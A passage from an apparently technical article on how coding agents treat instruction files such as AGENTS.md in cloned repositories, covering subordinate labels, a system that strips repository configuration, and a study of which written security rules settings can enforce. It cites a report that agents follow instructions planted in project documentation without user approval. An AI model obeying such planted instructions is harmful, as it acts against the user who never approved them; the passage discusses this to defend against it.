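of them. At the end, list the rules you followed.
```

One sentence in the personal file changed the agents' behavior in Xu and Wu's experiment, so this has a fair chance of working, though it is longer and untested.

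### Labels and subordinate notes

A tool can do more than a prompt because it assembles the model's input and has access to the file's path and Git history. It could put a line above the file's text, such as "AGENTS.md, from the library's maintainers. The user has not edited or confirmed this file." The tool should write that line itself and keep it separate from the file's text, or a maintainer could supply a more favorable one. It should also base "confirmed" on its own record of what the user did, since anyone can make a commit under another person's name.

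*Security model* (Faerber, 2026) describes a working system that runs the coding agent OpenCode inside other repositories, under rules that the system's owner sets. OpenCode has no option to ignore a repository's own configuration, so a script moves the configuration and instruction files out of the way before each run and puts them back afterwards. The script copies the text of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md into the prompt as notes that rank below the system's rules. The agent may use the notes to learn how the repository works, but the notes can't grant permissions or change how the agent behaves. The configuration files stay out of the run completely because they could run code.

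An earlier version also hid the instruction files, and Faerber's commit message from July 2026 explains why that failed. In one repository, agents needed AGENTS.md to know that when they delete a service, they also have to add a matching migration script, or the old service keeps running in production.

The label "subordinate" is only text, which a model may or may not follow, and Faerber reports no tests of it. The notes can't grant permissions because those come from files that the repository doesn't control. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) likewise distinguishes instructions, which are advisory, from permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation, which the software enforces.

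For a cloned library, the user's own instructions could take the place of the system's rules, with the maintainer's file below them as notes. Codex now ranks the two in the opposite order. This arrangement would be a poor default for a project the user wrote herself, because there she wants the agent to follow the file. The tool therefore needs a record of which files she has confirmed. Faerber's version also has a practical drawback, since an agent's edits to AGENTS.md are lost when the run ends.

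### Written rules that a setting can enforce

Some rules can be enforced without relying on the model. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how often Claude Code has a built-in control that could apply a written security rule without extra code. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026, extracted sentences containing words such as "never" and "ask before", and had a language model classify them. The model labeled 870 sentences as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 sentences.

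Only 4.4% of the security rules had a control that covered the whole rule. Counting controls that merely target the right command, folder or website raised the estimate to between 14% and 17%. These examples come from the study:

| Written rule | Built-in control |
|---|---|
| Never run `npm publish` | A deny rule blocks the command |
| Commit and push only when asked | An ask rule makes the tool check with the user first |
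| Run `npm publish` only when cutting a release | None, because a permission rule can't recognize a release |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | None, because permission rules don't read what a commit contains |

The extraction missed about a third of the security rules in a separate check, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, so the share of rules backed by a setting could differ in popular libraries. Yan also didn't count hooks or outside scanners, which may help enforce some of the remaining rules. Still, most written security rules have no setting behind them, and Yan found that their wording doesn't reveal which ones do. Yan suggests that tools show which rules have a setting and mark the rest as advisory, which would especially help someone reading a stranger's file for the first time.

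The programmer can use the same controls against a rule she doesn't want. If she adds an ask rule for `git push` to her own settings, Claude Code must ask her before pushing the release tag, and she no longer depends on the agent's judgment. The rule will also interrupt pushes she wants, and it might miss a push inside a script that the agent runs.

She could enforce the credit line with a Git hook, a `commit-msg` script in her own `.git/hooks` that rejects any message without the line. A permission rule can't do this, because the check depends on the text of the commit message. The script can't easily tell who wrote the change, so it would reject her handwritten commits too.

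### Whether the interruptions are worth it

Reading the files for twenty libraries takes about 80 minutes at the median length, which is reasonable for code she will build into her employer's product. But if she will delete a clone on Friday, reading its files may take longer than the fix she cloned it for. It then makes more sense to read the agent's closing report, which takes a few seconds.

A question stops the work until the user answers, so the agent should ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as pushing a tag, and rules that go against something she has said. It can mention the rest in its report. If it also asked about indentation and commit format, she might approve the tag without reading the question.

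These steps give her only limited protection against a hostile file. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) reports that agents with broad privileges follow instructions planted in project documentation without the user's explicit approval, wherever in the file the instructions appear. An agent fooled this way won't stop to ask, and its report will come after the damage. Deny rules and a sandbox are better defenses against hostile files, and they interrupt her less. The question and the agent's report are for honest files like the date library's, where the likely harm is a release she didn't want or a commit that breaks her employer's policy. Avoiding those seems worth one question and a few lines of text.
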